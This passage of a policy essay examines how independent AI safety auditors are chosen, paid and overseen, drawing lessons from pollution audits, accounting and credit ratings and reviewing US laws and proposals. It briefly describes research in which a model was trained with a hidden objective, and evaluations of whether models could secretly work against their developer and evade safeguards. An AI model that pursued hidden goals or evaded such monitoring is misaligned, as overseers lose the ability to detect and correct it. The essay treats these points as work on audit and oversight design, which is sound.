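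Re-checking a fixed share of audits would deter cheating less in AI than in Gujarat, because each AI auditor would have fewer clients. A Gujarat audit team could take up to 15 plants a year. If it faked every report, and each had a 20% chance of being re-checked, the chance that at least one would be re-checked was 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. For an AI auditor with two clients, the chance would be only 36%. However, with so few audits in total, a public evaluator such as CAISI could re-check part of every one.

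Checking an auditor's findings is harder for AI than for air pollution. Two teams can measure a chimney's dust with the same instruments and compare the result with a legal limit, but AI safety often has no agreed limit, and honest teams can disagree. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less reliable as tests move from single models to groups of AI agents. Paying auditors to agree with a second team could therefore encourage them all to run the same conventional tests.

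A safer check is to hide a known flaw in a model and see whether the auditor finds it. The economist David Rahman has shown in theory how an employer can keep an inspector honest by secretly changing what the inspector is supposed to detect. In a similar research exercise in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model much as a customer would, failed. Such a test measures an auditor's skill more than its honesty, but it would stop a developer from hiring an incompetent auditor and presenting the result as evidence that the model is safe.

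An audit also needs to reach someone with the power to act on it. No US federal agency has a general power to keep an AI model off the market, even if a private auditor reports a serious danger. The developer may fix the problem anyway, to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits. But the Gujarat plants that expected no serious penalty barely reduced their pollution, so honest auditing alone probably wouldn't change much at a developer determined to release a model.

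### What happened in accounting and credit ratings

The auditing of company accounts is an example of partial reform. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to register, inspect and punish the firms that audit listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, approves the board's budget. Most of the money comes from a compulsory levy on brokers, dealers and listed companies above a certain size. Listed companies pay according to their market value, so they cannot reduce their share by complaining about an inspection.

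The levy pays for the overseer, but a listed company still pays its own auditor. A committee of independent directors has to hire the auditor, rather than the managers whose accounts the auditor checks. Duflo and colleagues mention that three former SEC chairmen supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require this. They also found no other market in which the audited party did not hire its auditor directly.

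*Financial Assurance*, from NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy, judges the structure of financial auditing to be relatively effective and raises the idea of similar boards for AI auditors. However, the PCAOB's inspections of audits have had failures. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, some of them through people KPMG had hired from the board, and improved the paperwork in advance. An AI evaluator that re-checked private audits would also have to keep its plans secret, since its staff also move to and from the industry.

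Credit ratings show what can happen with less oversight. Companies that sell bonds usually pay an agency to rate how likely the bonds are to be repaid. In 2006, Moody's gave its top grade to large numbers of mortgage securities, and it later downgraded 83% of them. The collapse of house prices explains much of this, but two studies from 2011 suggest that the agencies' incentives also mattered. John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams at one agency and found that the team monitoring old ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by bond issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

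Credit rating agencies were not always honest, even though they had large market shares and well-known names to protect. An AI evaluator with a good reputation has more to lose from a false report than an unknown one, which is a reason to prefer established evaluators. But developers can find out which evaluators are lenient, and hire them, long before the public knows.

### What today's evaluators accept and may publish

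Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed METR, the best-known private evaluator, in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for evaluating their models, though it has used free access and computing credits. Those credits are worth a lot of money to a small non-profit, but losing them would hurt METR less than losing the money for its salaries.

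METR's dependence on access has affected what it may publish. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required the right to review and approve the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Readers could at least take this into account. An evaluator that refused all such terms would remain free to publish its findings, but would have less information to base them on.

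On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator can watch a model's training and question the engineers, and so can find problems that don't show up in the finished product.

Anthropic first chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies have also had a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture could lose much more than the audit fee if it published a damaging report. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess, and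 Accenture doesn't seem to meet that standard. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding aren't settled, and it has been discussing pilots with non-profits that would pay for their own work.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and a company does need to protect its secrets. But Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. Evaluators gain little from working alongside engineers who think they could be fired for answering frankly.

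On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't answer.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its report, even when that information is evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts weaken the report. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms are fairly good because they make it hard for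 OpenAI to hide that it has withheld evidence.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but pointed out that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI gives evaluators what it thinks each evaluation needs, which can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of a model. It also decides whether to invite them back. A four-month project gives Apollo enough time to find a problem but little time to check whether OpenAI has fixed it.

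### An accord, a statute and two bills

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee receive the reports. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027, CNA reported.

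Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no agency to supervise it, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It also doesn't name any auditors or specify what they must test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its safeguards, agree on a narrow test, and advertise the favourable result. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

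The board committee could become the most useful part of the accord if it had the sole power to hire and dismiss the safety auditor. Independent directors at listed companies choose the financial auditor, but the accord only has them oversee the safety audit and receive reports. The change would cost nothing and require no new law, though it would help less at a company where the chief executive in effect controls the board.

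Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. From 2028, the largest developers must each year hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, according to the law firm Skadden's guide *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, notes that developers must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents they have published. This gives private auditors a legal right to information, a right that neither CAISI nor AISI has.

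The auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But the developer can still hire a friendlier auditor the next year. Gujarat's old system shows how much that can matter, since its rules also looked strict and auditors still lied on a large scale.

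The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The law lists subjects that a framework must cover, such as catastrophic risks and cybersecurity, but the developer writes the framework itself. A developer will find it easier to pass with vague commitments than with demanding ones. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have built up over decades but AI auditors have only begun to write.

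Developers must publish a summary of the audit within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general also receive the results. Carahsoft, a supplier of government technology, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for a frontier developer compared with EU fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. An attorney general with evidence of a broken promise could also embarrass the company, which is probably the more serious threat.

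California legislators proposed two other designs in 2025. SB 813, as first drafted, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could volunteer for certification, and would choose and pay the approved organisation themselves. In return, they would get some protection in court if sued over harm from a certified model. The attorney general could withdraw an organisation's approval.

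Fathom, a non-profit that backed SB 813, argues for this kind of system in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. It wants the government to set the safety outcomes and licensed private experts to compete over how to verify them. Competition could produce better tests than a slow public agency would, but it could also reward the most lenient certifier, as it did in Gujarat. A certificate would be worth more under SB 813 because it would help the developer in court. Unless the attorney general regularly re-checked certified models, the bill could have made a weak audit more valuable to a developer than no audit.

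The other bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. That would have made it easier to identify bad auditors, but developers would still have chosen and paid their auditors. When Illinois passed its law, neither California nor New York required annual audits.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models should give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Free access helps evaluators that refuse the developers' money, though the developers still have a large say in which evaluators get access.

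### A clearinghouse for AI audits

The Federation of American Scientists made the proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment on 28 September 2026, the day before the accord. Under its plan, a federal clearinghouse would accredit private AI auditors, set minimum standards for them and assign them to developers. Developers who opted in would pay fees to fund the system. The Federation reasons partly that *Trump v. Slaughter* has made it harder for government agencies to be neutral testers, so Congress should have the agencies oversee private testers.

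| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who accredits? | Who can dismiss the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's new system | Researchers, at random | Central pool | State regulator | Not the plant |
| US company accounts | Independent directors | The company; a levy funds the overseer | PCAOB | Independent directors; PCAOB can bar a firm |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer, unless the auditor funds itself | Nobody | Developer |
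| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | No licence, but the law requires expertise | Developer, at least by not renewing |
| California SB 813, as first drafted | Developer, from an approved list | Developer | Attorney general | Developer; attorney general can withdraw approval |
| California AB 1405, as drafted | Developer | Developer | State agency enrols auditors | Developer |
| Proposed clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Developers who opt in, through fees | Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse, but a developer can opt out |

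The opt-in is the weakest part of the plan. A developer that can't dismiss its auditor could still leave the system after a bad report, and the threat to leave would give the largest payers influence over the clearinghouse. If fees depended on revenue and one developer paid 40% of them, the clearinghouse's managers would have to consider their staff's salaries before assigning that developer a demanding auditor. A compulsory levy like the PCAOB's would solve this but would need more support in Congress. An easier alternative would be to require developers to commit for five years at a time and pay in advance.

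Developers would also object on security grounds. An auditor with deep access could leak a model or be hacked, and a company that chooses its own auditor can pick one whose precautions it trusts. The clearinghouse could partly address this concern by setting strict security standards and letting a developer reject one assigned auditor for stated reasons. Without a limit, developers would keep rejecting auditors until they got the one they wanted.

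Assigning auditors also takes time away from the audit, because each new team has to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this learning takes a lot of time. For AI, a fixed term of perhaps three years would let the auditor learn the systems without worrying about renewal. The clearinghouse would then assign someone else.

No assignment system can work without enough auditors. Barnes has said METR struggles to hire enough researchers even when it has the money, according to Business Standard. If only three or four organisations can do the work, disqualifying many of them for conflicts of interest would leave a clearinghouse with too few to assign. Steady income from fees could attract new organisations, but training people to test frontier models would probably take years.

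History suggests that the companies would resist having auditors assigned to them. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a plan by Senator Al Franken under which a board would assign rating agencies to certain complex securities, so that sellers couldn't shop for good ratings. The final law required a study instead, and the SEC never adopted the plan. Bad ratings had played an obvious part in the financial crisis two years before the vote, and AI has had no comparable disaster.

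A pooled fund outside the government would be easier to start. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one run by an independent non-profit, with clear rules on who qualifies as an assessor. It cites the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, but the companies' industry body took over that fund when its first manager closed. A new fund's founding documents should name a successor manager from outside the industry.

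### Does private auditing escape politics?

Private auditing moves testing out of the government, but someone still has to decide who counts as an auditor. The PCAOB is formally a private non-profit, and its staff aren't federal employees. But the SEC appoints its members, and in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that protected them from dismissal without cause. The SEC removed the board's chairman in 2021 and asked a later chair to resign in 2025. In both cases, a new president had recently appointed a new head of the SEC.

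An AI accreditor would face the same pressure. The draft Great American AI Act would give the job of licensing auditors to CAISI, which already takes instructions from the White House. An administration that disliked a developer could approve only auditors known to be harsh on it, or assign those auditors to it through the clearinghouse. It could also delay the licence of an organisation that had published something awkward. Other auditors would notice, and some would become more careful without being asked.

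But officials would find it harder to suppress reports by controlling auditors' licences than by controlling a public evaluator. They apparently only had to tell CAISI to stop its reports. To silence ten private auditors through their licences, they would have to take action against each one, usually give reasons, and perhaps defend those reasons in court. They would also have trouble blocking a finished report. Officials could still threaten auditors in private, but more people would be able to expose the threats.

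The law could further limit the accreditor's influence by letting it judge an auditor's skill, security and conflicts of interest but forbidding it to see findings before publication. If the accreditor also assigned auditors, it could use a public lottery so that it couldn't match friendly auditors with favoured companies. An auditor whose licence is refused or withdrawn should get written reasons and a quick appeal.

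Having several accreditors would also make it harder for one government to control the whole profession. An auditor that lost favour with the federal government could still work under Illinois law, which the state's elected attorney general enforces. But developers could look for the state with the lowest standards. A federal law that overrode state AI laws would prevent this, but it would also leave every auditor dependent on a single federal licence.

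Under the accord, officials have no licences to withhold, but they can still put pressure on the developers, who choose the auditors and depend on the government for contracts and export permissions. If the White House wanted an auditor to examine a subject less closely, it could ask the developer to leave that subject out of the audit contract, and neither would have to tell the public.
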